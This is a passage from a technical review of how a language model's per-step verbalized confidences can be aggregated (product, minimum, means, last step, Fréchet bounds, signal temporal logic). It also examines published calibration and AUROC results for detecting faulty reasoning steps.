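The smallest step confidence is the upper Fréchet bound, so it is never too low if the standalone confidences are accurate. It is exactly right when each step relies on the one before and a step that relies on an error counts as wrong. The last step can then be right only if all the others are, so its standalone confidence is both the smallest in the chain and the probability that the whole chain is right. In the ten-step example, that probability is 60%. In the two-step example, the minimum is 0.82, much closer to the true 0.81 than the product was. The difference of 0.01 is the probability that step 2 is right and step 1 is wrong.

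Whether such a chain is realistic depends on what counts as a right step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the convention that every step after a wrong one is also wrong, but acknowledges that a step may be labeled "correct" even after a mistake, because steps do not always depend on everything before them.

If each step's confidence assumes that the earlier steps are right, the minimum is too high as a score for the whole chain. Ten steps at 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95, but the chance that all ten are right is about 0.60.

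The minimum can also serve as an alarm, which requires no claim about the probability that every step is right. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* uses it this way, so that one doubtful step is enough to flag the whole response. A reader can set a threshold and go straight to the step that triggered the alarm. However, the paper defines each $p_i$ as the probability that a response is *incorrect* and then takes the smallest. In the five-step example, that would be 0.01, the error probability of the safest step. The alarm works only if it uses the smallest confidence in being right, or equivalently the largest probability of error.

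The paper's choice of rule also fits poorly with how it trains some of its scorers. These scorers are trained on corrected versions of the earlier responses, so they learn to score a step given that the previous steps are right. Under this conditional reading, the product of the step confidences gives the chance that every step is right.

The minimum ignores every step except the weakest. A chain with one step at 0.60 and four certain steps scores 0.60, the same as a chain with five steps at 0.60, though their products are 0.60 and 0.078. The product, by contrast, can be low even if no step is much less certain than the others. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, which uses both rules in training, gives the example of ten claims at 80%, whose product is 11%. The model would have to give one of the claims 11% to get the same score from the minimum.

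### An early comparison of product and minimum

Lightman and colleagues compared the two rules in 2023, using their trained scorer rather than stated confidences. For each of 500 problems from the MATH set, they had a model generate 1,860 solutions, picked the one with the highest score and checked its answer. Their human labellers had marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" included steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions, so the researchers tried counting neutral steps both as right and as wrong.

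| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500, and which rule is better depends on how neutral steps are treated. Lightman and colleagues chose the product with neutral steps counted as right, and noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

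A likely reason for the small difference is that only the top of each ranking mattered. Among 1,860 candidates, some will often have high scores at every step, and these rank high under either rule. The test also used only the order of solutions to the same problem, so it could not show whether 0.482 or 0.60 is the better probability for an explanation like the one above, which is what a reader with a single explanation needs to know.

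### Averages, length and padding

If the step confidences are standalone, their *arithmetic mean* is the expected share of steps that are right. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because expectations always add. In the five-step example the mean is 0.878, so the reader should expect 4.39 of the five steps to be right. The mean is useful for giving partial credit, but an explanation with nine right steps and one fatal error still fails, even though 90% of its steps are right.

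The *geometric mean* of *n* step confidences is the *n*th root of their product. If every step had this confidence, the product would be the same. For explanations with the same number of steps, the geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product. Because it removes the effect of length, it measures quality per step, not the probability that the explanation is right.

The table shows the score each rule gives to the five-step example, to the same example preceded by five restated premises with confidence 1.0, and to chains whose steps all have confidence 0.95.

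| Rule | Five steps | With five restatements | Ten steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.599 | 0.358 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.878 | 0.939 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.864 | 0.930 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0 |

The product falls from 0.599 to 0.358 when the chain doubles in length. This drop is correct if each added step carries a 5% risk of a new error, and in that case the rules that stay at 0.95 understate the risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* also assumes a constant error rate and notes that the position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution. With an error rate *e*, the first error falls on step *t* with probability $(1-e)^{t-1}e$, and the chance of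 no error in *n* steps is $(1-e)^n$.

But the fall can also be an artefact of how the model divides its reasoning. If it splits one step at 0.95 into two, each new step needs a confidence of about 0.975 to leave the product unchanged. If the model instead writes 0.95 beside every step out of habit, the more detailed version gets a lower score, although it contains the same reasoning and is easier to check.

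Small biases also build up in a product. Suppose the model writes 95% beside each of ten steps when the true conditional probability is 90%. The product is about 60%, but the true chance that all ten steps are right is about 35%. If there are enough labelled steps, it is therefore better to correct the step confidences before multiplying them.

Padding affects the averages most. The five restatements raise the arithmetic mean from 0.878 to 0.939 and the geometric mean from 0.864 to 0.930, though the reasoning is no better. A model could therefore raise its mean score by repeating the question. The minimum stays the same. The product also stays the same, but only because each restatement has a confidence of exactly 1.0. At 0.99 each, the restatements would lower the product to 0.459.

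One remedy is to record separately whether each step is correct and whether it is useful. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) gives each step a validity score and a redundancy score; a redundant step is valid but does not help solve the problem. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step "OK" rather than "GOOD" if it is correct but only restates earlier information or offers encouragement. An average over only the steps that advance the argument would not rise when the model adds restatements.

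### The last step

If the numbers are outcome confidences, each one estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The last one is based on the whole chain, so there is no reason to combine it with the earlier ones. In the ten-step chain, accurate outcome confidences are 60% at every step. Multiplying them gives 0.6%, because multiplication treats them as ten independent predictions that must all come true.

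Using the minimum confidence as the score discards useful information when confidence recovers. For example, confidence in the final answer may fall to 30% after a risky step and rise to 90% when a check succeeds, but the score would still be 30%.

*AutoPSV* (2024) supports the last-step rule with a theorem about scorers trained only on whether the final answer was right. If such a scorer has optimal parameters, its score for the first *t* steps estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there.

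Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether the best rule depends on what the scores mean. They trained some scorers on labels from Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution eight times from a given step and the label depends on whether the completions reach the right answer. They trained others on direct judgements of each step by humans or a language model. They then used each scorer to choose the best of eight solutions. Choosing by the last step's score worked better than using the product or the minimum for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on direct judgements. This is good evidence that no rule is best in general, although it comes from trained scorers and concerns only the choice between solutions.

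The same paper reports that in four existing scorers, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the responses. For those responses, taking the minimum gives the same result as taking the last step's score, so a rule that seems to look for the weakest step in the reasoning mostly assesses the answer.

The last step's confidence is a poor choice of overall score when the confidences are conditional. In the five-step example it is 0.95, which does not reflect the 0.60 for the step just before it.

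### Weights, learned scores and the model's own total

Some steps matter more than others, and a weighted product can reflect this:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{\,w_i}.$$

A weight of 0 removes a step, such as a restatement, and a weight of 1 keeps it in full. Setting every weight to 1/*n* gives the geometric mean. With weights other than 0 and 1, the score is no longer the probability that all the steps are right, so the weights need another justification, usually that the score predicts outcomes well.

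One can also fit the whole rule to data. A simple version would be a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$\log\frac{C}{1-C} = a + b\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log c_i + d\,\min_i c_i + e\,n.$$

The researcher estimates *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* from explanations with known outcomes. *C* then estimates the probability of the labeled outcome, which may be that every step is right or that the answer is right. The fitted rule can correct for average overconfidence and for the typical dependence between steps. But it may fail on problems unlike those in the data, and it cannot recover information that the step confidences lack. For example, if a model writes 100% beside every step, the rule gives the same score to every explanation of the same length.

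A model can avoid this last limit by also scoring the text as a whole. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology laboratory protocols, scores each step and has a separate output for the complete protocol. That output reached an average precision of 93.51% (a ranking measure on which 100% is perfect), compared with 91.83% for an outcome reward model. The improvement is small, but the step scores also help to locate errors.

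Tanneru and colleagues ask the model for an overall number, which is likewise a judgement of the whole. In principle, the model can consider things a fixed formula misses, such as an assumption shared by several steps or a step that does not affect the answer. But the number need not agree with the step confidences, and the model may have produced it in the same habitual way.

The Fréchet bounds can be used to check whether the stated confidences are consistent, without an answer key. Suppose the five-step explanation ends with an overall confidence of 0.90. If the step confidences are standalone and 0.90 is the model's confidence that all its reasoning is right, the numbers are inconsistent, because all the steps together can't be more likely to be right than the least certain one, which has 0.60. If 0.90 is the model's confidence in the answer, it is consistent with the step confidences.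 An answer confidence of 0.30 would be too low if right steps guarantee a right answer, because Adams's result then requires at least 0.39. If the step confidences are conditional, the check is stricter, because confidence in the whole reasoning should equal their product, 0.482.

The numbers can pass the check and still be inaccurate. In the peaches example, the model wrote 100% beside all three steps, so the upper and lower bounds are both 100%. The only consistent overall confidence is therefore 100%, which adds no information to the step confidences.

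### Right answers from wrong steps

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* defines a correct step by two axioms: if all the steps are correct, the answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is wrong. Under this definition, the probability that every step is correct equals the probability that the answer is right, so one score represents both. The definition is convenient for a proof, but ordinary solutions break the second axiom when they reach the right answer despite an incorrect step.

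*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* found 60 cases among 879 GSM8K problems in which the model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. In one, the model assumed that Mico and Marco were 5 and 15 years old, although the problem gave neither age. The problem required only the sum of their ages, so the assumption did not affect the answer. Errors can also cancel, as when two sign errors restore the correct sign. A model may also correct its own mistake, and *VersaPRM* counts a step that repairs an earlier error as a good one.

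*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a similar share: 66 of 996 right answers, or 6.6%, had a process score of 3 or less. Some of those solutions may have been unusual rather than wrong, since the paper's grading guidelines reward covering a standard set of steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions by hand and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. A right answer is therefore likely to be the least reliable sign of right steps on the hardest problems, where a reader most needs help.

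Suppose that right steps always give a right answer. Let *P* be the probability that every step is right, and let *g* be the probability that the answer is right when at least one step is wrong. Then

$$\Pr(A = 1) = P + (1 - P)\,g.$$

On a question with four options, a wrong explanation may still end on the right option about a quarter of the time. With *P* = 0.482 and *g* = 0.25, the probability of a right answer is 0.61. The product can therefore be perfectly calibrated for the explanation but look badly underconfident when tested against the answers. Xiong and colleagues used the product as a confidence in the answer, to reduce overconfidence. It never exceeds the smallest step confidence, so it usually lowers the score, but not necessarily by the right amount.

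The supposition that the steps entail the answer may also be false. An explanation may contain only true steps but leave out a step the answer depends on, or copy its result wrongly into the final line. In that case, even Adams's lower bound does not apply to the answer.

Combining confidences is also difficult because an explanation often contains more than one chain of reasoning. Suppose an explanation gives two separate reasons why a patient must not take a certain drug, and each reason is enough on its own. If each is right with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Adding the second reason therefore raises the support for the answer from 0.80 to 0.96, but it lowers the product of the confidences from 0.80 to 0.64 and leaves the minimum at 0.80.

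For several independent routes to the same conclusion, the chance that at least one route is sound is

$$1 - \prod_{r}\Bigl(1 - \prod_{i \in r} c_i\Bigr),$$

where the inner product runs over the steps in route *r* and uses conditional confidences. This formula fails if the routes share a step, because a mistake there would break both. A side remark that no later step uses should drop out of the calculation altogether. To apply any of this, one needs to know which steps rely on which. A numbered list gives the order of the steps but not these connections, so the model or a grader would have to supply them.

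### Scoring the shape of the sequence

Apart from the last-step rule and the formula for routes, the rules so far ignore the order of the step confidences. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) propose treating the confidences as a signal that changes over time. They score it with *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language that engineers use to state requirements on signals in areas such as motion planning. They do this because a sharp rise in confidence just after a doubtful step can mislead, since the later step may depend on the doubtful one.

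The method first reshapes the sequence $c_1, \dots, c_T$ into $\tilde c_1, \dots, \tilde c_T$ in one of four ways:

- Causal minimum smoothing keeps each confidence within a margin δ of the lowest earlier one: $\tilde c_t = \min(c_t,\ \min_{i<t} c_i + \delta)$.
- Exponential decay smoothing mixes each value with the earlier ones: $\tilde c_t = \alpha c_t + (1-\alpha)\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c_i$.
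- Monotonic penalty smoothing replaces $c_t$ by $(c_{t-1}+c_t)/2$ if the previous confidence was below a threshold τ and the new one is higher.
- Guarded smoothing caps $c_t$ at τ + ε if the previous confidence was below τ.

With δ = 0.05, the first method turns the five-step example into 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.65. The low confidence at step 4 now carries over to step 5, and the mean drops from 0.878 to 0.81. This resembles converting conditional confidences to standalone ones, but δ determines the size of the carry-over, not any probability that step 5 depends on step 4. The second formula oddly divides a sum of *t* − 1 values by *t*, so it lowers even a constant sequence.

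The next stage tests the reshaped sequence against one of three requirements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{eventually confident:}\quad & \Diamond_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(\tilde c_t > \tau),\\
\text{always stable or increasing:}\quad & \Box_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(\tilde c_t - \tilde c_{t-1} \ge -\varepsilon),\\
\text{locally smooth:}\quad & \Box_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(|\tilde c_t - \tilde c_{t-1}| \le \delta).
\end{aligned}
$$

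The diamond means "at some step between $t_1$ and $t_2$", and the box means "at every step between them". The score is the *robustness*, the margin by which the sequence meets the requirement, with negative margins set to 0. Under the usual definition of robustness, the three margins over the whole chain are

$$\max_t \tilde c_t - \tau, \qquad \min_t(\tilde c_t - \tilde c_{t-1}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \delta - \max_t|\tilde c_t - \tilde c_{t-1}|.$$

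Written out like this, the scores look less like measures of sound reasoning. The first depends only on the most confident step, so one step at 0.99 can outweigh any number of doubtful ones. The other two depend only on changes between steps. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5 and unsmoothed sequences, the five-step example scores 0.11 on both stability and smoothness because its confidence drops by 0.39 at step 4, while a sequence with 0.30 at every step scores 0.50 on both.

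Mao and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-7B, an open model, on multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. They took 432 questions from 2010 to 2022 and had OpenAI's o1 rewrite each one twice, for a total of 1,296 problems. The confidences came from three sources: token probabilities, the model's evaluation of itself, and an "internal" analysis of features such as logical consistency and agreement between solution paths. Only self-evaluation is close to verbalized confidence. The table gives the ECE and Brier score for each source, with the best result of any temporal-logic variant in each column.

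| Method | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, self-evaluation | ECE, internal | Brier, token probabilities | Brier, self-evaluation | Brier, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence for the answer | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.339 | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| The same after histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.259 |
| Mean over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.225 | 0.498 | 0.564 |
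| Mean after causal minimum smoothing | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.218 | 0.442 | 0.537 |
| Best temporal-logic score | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.238 |

For self-evaluation, ECE fell sharply, from 0.542 with the plain mean to 0.076 with the best temporal-logic score. However, Mao and colleagues chose the temporal-logic thresholds by a grid search on held-out data, which the plain mean did not use. Histogram binning is a fairer comparison because it also learns from labelled answers. It replaces each confidence with the share of right answers among held-out cases with similar confidence, and its ECE for self-evaluation was 0.095. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.069 for binning and 0.040 for the best temporal-logic score, so the difference between 0.095 and 0.076 could easily be chance. With token probabilities, the smoothed mean had a lower ECE than any temporal-logic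 variant.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. Most of the temporal-logic scores lie between 0.22 and 0.25, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever the accuracy. (The paper's text gives 0.056 as the best Brier score for internal confidences, but that is the ECE. Its table has 0.253 for the same setting.) The thresholds could explain how ECE became so low when the Brier scores were little better than a constant's. A flat sequence gets a stability score of ε and a smoothness score of δ, whatever its level. If a model gives nearly the same confidence at every step, the grid search can bring ECE close to 0 by setting the threshold near the model's accuracy, even if the resulting score is almost the same for right and wrong answers. Mao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown whether this happened.

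## How well prompted step confidences track errors

An aggregation rule can pick out a faulty explanation only if the model states lower confidence for faulty steps than for sound ones. Several groups have studied the confidences that models state when prompted, without special training. Most compared these confidences with final answers or did not check them, so there is little direct evidence about steps.

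### Numbers that hardly vary

Tanneru and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that were current in 2023: InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They drew 100 random questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain math word problems, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and Sports Understanding contains sentences about sport that the model judges as plausible or not. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% across the datasets and both types of explanation (chains of thought and word-importance scores). It varied little and was slightly lower for the two commonsense datasets than for the word problems. The paper does not specify which of the three models the average covers, or whether it comes from the step confidences or the overall confidence.

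Tanneru and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident, but their data do not quite establish this because they did not compare the stated confidences with whether the explanations were right. GPT-4 answered 93.6% of GSM8K questions correctly when Xiong and colleagues had it reason step by step, so an average stated confidence near 94% could be about right for that model on that dataset. Tanneru and colleagues also argue that if every explanation comes with the same confidence, readers cannot use it to judge which explanations to trust. This argument does not depend on knowing which explanations are right.

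If a model writes the same confidence beside every step in every explanation, the minimum, both means and the last-step rule return a constant, while the product and the lower Fréchet bound depend only on the number of steps. The product might still have an AUROC above 0.5, because long explanations tend to go with hard problems, but counting the steps would give the same ranking. Anyone who claims that a product of step confidences detects errors should therefore show that it does so better than a step count.

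A high average does not by itself make the numbers useless, because right steps could still get slightly higher confidences than wrong ones. The harm comes from ties at the top of the scale. Let *t* be the share of wrong outputs to which the model gives its highest value. Each of these can at best tie with a right output, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{t}{2}.$$

If 80% of the wrong steps have a confidence of 100%, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.6, even if every right step also has a confidence of 100%.

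### The product of step confidences, tested on answers

Xiong and colleagues compared their Multi-Step prompt with four others on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other four were a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt that asks for one confidence at the end, Self-Probing, and Top-K, which asks for several guesses with a probability for each. The five datasets were GSM8K, StrategyQA, Date Understanding (short problems about calendar dates), and exam questions in professional law and business ethics. For Multi-Step, they multiplied the step confidences to get a single score, which they judged by whether the final answer was right.

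For GPT-3.5, the paper's appendix allows a comparison between one confidence at the end of the reasoning and the product of several:

| Dataset | Accuracy, one confidence | Accuracy, Multi-Step | ECE, one confidence | ECE, Multi-Step | AUROC, one confidence | AUROC, Multi-Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.3% | 76.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Date Understanding | 73.2% | 63.6% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
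| StrategyQA | 67.9% | 68.7% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Professional law | 51.7% | 49.6% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 61.0% | 61.6% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The mean ECE hardly changes, from 0.244 to 0.238. The mean AUROC rises from 0.554 to 0.600, with most of the gain coming from Date Understanding. Top-K did better on discrimination, with a mean AUROC of 0.652, although the model isn't asked for reasoning and got only 22.8% of GSM8K right. Its lead in calibration is less certain, because its mean ECE is 0.178 in one table and 0.246 in another.

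Xiong and colleagues show the Multi-Step results for GPT-4 only as bars in a chart. They report that Self-Probing outperformed the plain prompt most consistently on GPT-4, and that Top-K performed best on GPT-3.5. No prompt performed best on every dataset and model.

The GSM8K row is puzzling because multiplying the step confidences should reduce overconfidence, yet the ECE doubled. If GPT-3.5 had written 100% beside every step, the product would always have been 1 and the ECE would have been 1 − 0.762 = 0.238, close to the reported 0.22. Perhaps the model rarely wrote anything below 100% on these problems, which would fit the near-constant numbers that Tanneru and colleagues found on word problems. But ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so products that were far too low could give the same figure.

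The rise in AUROC on Date Understanding is also hard to interpret. Accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points with the Multi-Step prompt, so the two AUROC values describe different sets of mistakes. Some of the AUROC for the product of the step confidences may also come from the number of steps alone, and the paper doesn't include step count as a baseline. Above all, a test on final answers cannot show whether the faulty step received a low confidence.

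### Scoring each step or the whole response

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* addresses the question more directly because it has labels for individual steps. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, for two kinds of task. On GSM8K, the model writes a formula at each step, sends it to a calculator and continues with the result, taking 5.1 steps on average. On CoQA, it answers a series of questions about a text, and each answer counts as a step. GPT-5 labelled the responses, and the researchers checked 100 from each dataset by hand, agreeing with more than 96% of the labels.

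They then compared several ways of scoring the responses, applying each to the whole response and to every step. To get the model's own stated confidence, they prompted it for one number overall or for a number at the end of each step. The table gives the AUROC.

| Source of the score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
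| Llama-3.2-11B as a prompted judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a prompted judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| The model's token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Trained regression scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

On GSM8K, asking for a confidence at every step did not help. The paper reports that a threshold on these stepwise confidences could catch at most 10% of errors without flagging everything, so the other 90% had the top confidence. The bound for ties then limits the AUROC to 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. The measured AUROC was 0.546, which is possible only if the model lowered its confidence in at most about 2% of the cases where it was right. A lower confidence from this model was therefore a real warning, although it accompanied only one error in ten.

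On CoQA, scoring by step raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from chance to 0.624. Catching 90% of the errors would still mean falsely flagging 59% of the correct outputs. Part of the improvement may come from conversation length, because the paper's method combines the step scores into one flag for the whole conversation, and a longer conversation has more chances both to contain an error and to produce a low score. It is unclear from the results section whether the step column counts conversations or single answers. If it counts single answers, the two columns measure different tasks, because finding a wrong answer differs from finding a conversation that contains one.

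The paper's formula takes the smallest probability of error where it should take the largest, probably because of a notation error. The text describes flagging a response if any score exceeds the threshold, and the regression scorer could hardly have reached 0.907 using only the lowest error probability in each response.

Scoring each step can be worse than scoring the whole solution. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC fell from 0.880 for whole solutions to 0.670 by step. A judge of the whole solution has the final answer and can compare it with its own. A judge of a single step has only the text up to that point, so it cannot use a later contradiction to detect an error. For a capable judge of short problems, that loss may outweigh the benefit of looking closely at each step.

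The regression scorer had the highest step-level score on both datasets. To build it, the researchers took a copy of Llama-3.2-11B, replaced the part that produces text with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on labelled responses. It scored 0.907 on GSM8K, against 0.546 for the stated confidence, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the scorer learned from labels for the same dataset, while the stated confidence came only from a prompt. Fine-tuning on the task may also have made the model worse at stating its confidence. Llama-3.2-11B without that fine-tuning, prompted as a judge, had a step-level score of 0.676.

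It is uncertain how far such a scorer's lead carries over to new kinds of questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* trained scorers on ten datasets and tested them on six others. The best had an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.603 for stated confidence. This gap is much smaller than the one on GSM8K, but the two are not directly comparable because these figures are for final answers from reasoning models.

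Step confidences should be most useful when the answer is right and a step is wrong, since checking the answer will not reveal the problem. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* reports how many of its 60 such cases, out of 879 GSM8K problems, each method flagged:

| Source of the score | Flagged by the whole-response score | Flagged by the step scores |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 5% | 0% |
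| Llama-3.2-11B as a prompted judge | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a prompted judge | 50% | 30% |
| Trained regression scorer | 37% | 60% |

The step-by-step self-reports caught none of the 60 cases. With a sample of this size, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, but even that would be of little use to a reader. The regression scorer's 60% is harder to judge because a scorer that raises more alarms will catch more errors, and the paper gives no false alarm rate. Some of the 60 cases may not be errors, since they make up 6.8% of the solutions and the check on the labels does not rule out that up to 4% are mislabeled.

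The paper reports calibration only against final answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence was 0.317 for whole responses and 0.313 by step. The model answered 65.6% of the problems correctly, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given an ECE of 0.344.

### Confidence in separate facts

Free-form steps are hard to label because two people may divide or phrase the same reasoning differently. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this difficulty by having the model write its evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object. For the question of whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first, the evidence is two triplets, one for the year of each director's first award. A model may date Kurosawa's to 1980 instead of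 1951 and still give the right answer, because Tarantino's came in 1994.

The main test used 1,000 questions from JEMHopQA, a Japanese dataset whose questions require two or three facts each. GPT-4.1 marked each of the model's triplets right or wrong by comparing it with the correct triplets included in the dataset. One of the researchers checked 300 responses and agreed with 93% to 95% of these judgements, depending on the model.

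Ishii and colleagues compared a single stated confidence for the whole chain with a confidence for each triplet, given as a number or one of 13 phrases. They also sampled ten times and used the share of samples containing a triplet as its confidence. In the table, "area" is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which plots the accuracy of the most confident outputs against the share of outputs kept. An uninformative score gets an area equal to the overall accuracy, so these values are not comparable with AUROC.

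| Confidence | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | GPT-4.1-mini, area | Llama-4-Maverick, ECE | Llama-4-Maverick, area | Phi-4, ECE | Phi-4, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the chain | 0.295 | 0.728 | 0.285 | 0.712 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| A number for each triplet | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.316 | 0.710 | 0.508 | 0.574 |
| The same, after free reasoning | 0.305 | 0.754 | 0.295 | 0.716 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
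| A phrase for each triplet | 0.288 | 0.669 | 0.297 | 0.652 | 0.491 | 0.457 |
| Share of ten samples | 0.172 | 0.781 | 0.190 | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.695 |

Asking for a confidence in each triplet, rather than one for the whole chain, did not make the models' stated confidences better calibrated. The ECE was nearly the same at both levels for GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4, and slightly worse by triplet for Llama-4-Maverick. The area clearly improved only for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's text claims that triplet confidences have a lower ECE and a larger area than the single number for the chain, but this is true only of the sampled confidences.

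Ishii and colleagues improved the calibration of some confidences afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by a constant fitted to labelled data. This reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini's phrases from 0.288 to 0.054, but it left their order unchanged, and the phrases still had the smallest area of any method for that model. The ECE of Phi-4's stated numbers fell only from 0.508 to 0.326. One possible reason is that a confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so division can't lower it unless the researcher first replaces it with a value such as 0.999.

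The paper's summary reports an ROC-AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of up to 0.84 for detecting right answers with wrong evidence. The score was the lowest triplet confidence in each response, estimated by repeated sampling rather than stated by the model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 across the three models, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for a single stated confidence in the whole chain. This comparison changes both the method and the level of detail. In an appendix test that used only stated confidences, the triplet confidences also beat the answer confidence for every model, so some of the benefit comes from the level of detail. Because the 0.84 came from sampling, it does not show how well a model can report its own errors.

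Even the sampled confidences missed some errors, mostly ones that resembled the truth. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triplets that had appeared in all ten samples. In 49% of them, a number or date was close to the true one, such as 1873 for 1871, and in another 38% the model had confused similar names or related things. Readers are also likely to miss such errors because the false value looks plausible.

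The results modestly support Xiong and colleagues' hope that rating each step would help a model judge its answer. When the models already had to give evidence and an answer confidence, adding a confidence for each triplet lowered the ECE of the answer confidence from 0.280 to 0.266 for GPT-4.1-mini, from 0.326 to 0.240 for Llama-4-Maverick and from 0.440 to 0.426 for Phi-4. Only the change for Llama-4-Maverick is large. Accuracy changed little, so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement.

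However, a triplet is only a recalled fact. In the film example, the model also has to compare the two years, and no confidence covers that comparison. The results therefore apply more to explanations that depend on facts than to mathematical or logical arguments, where the facts may all be correct and the mistake may lie in the reasoning from them.

### Which models the evidence covers

All these step-level results come from models that are older or smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and newer models may well do better. When Xiong and colleagues tested a plain prompt, the mean AUROC of answer confidence over eight datasets rose from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.551 for GPT-3.5 and 0.627 for GPT-4. That improvement is not large for such a big difference in ability, and it may not extend to confidence in individual steps.

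The confidence that reasoning models state in their answers also tracks errors poorly. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* tested six open reasoning models, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. Their stated answer confidence had a mean ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. These models wrote far longer chains than GPT-4 did in 2023, yet their AUROC was no higher than GPT-4's average. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

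### What a fair test needs

Testing step confidences requires a label for every step, and the label must match the kind of probability the prompt requests. The labels also have to be very accurate, because wrong steps are usually rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong and a grader mislabels 4% of both the wrong and the right steps. It will mark 48 of the wrong steps as wrong, but also 38 of the right ones, so almost half of the steps it marks as wrong are right. Measured against these labels, even confidences that perfectly separated wrong steps from right ones would have an AUROC of only about 0.78. Rechecking every step marked as wrong would remove most of this noise with little extra work.

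A comparison of ways to get step confidences has to use the same steps for each. One could have a model write an explanation with its confidences inline, then remove the numbers before dividing the text into steps and giving it to graders. Other prompts and scorers could then be used to rate the same steps. This would avoid the problem with the Multi-Step results, where every prompt led to different answers and different mistakes. It would also show whether each score predicts errors better than simple baselines, such as the position of a step or the number of steps in the explanation.

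ECE alone doesn't show whether confidences track errors, since a constant confidence can have an ECE of 0. A pooled AUROC can also mislead if the model only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. For example, suppose a model gives 95% to each of five steps in an easy problem, all of them right, and 70% to each of five steps in a hard problem, one of them wrong. The AUROC over all ten steps is (5 + 4 × ½)/9 ≈ 0.78, but within the hard problem it is 0.5, so the confidences don't help a reader find the wrong step.

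The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately within each explanation that has at least one right and one wrong step, and then to average. If there are *K* such explanations and $A_k$ is the AUROC within explanation *k*, the measure is

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k.$$

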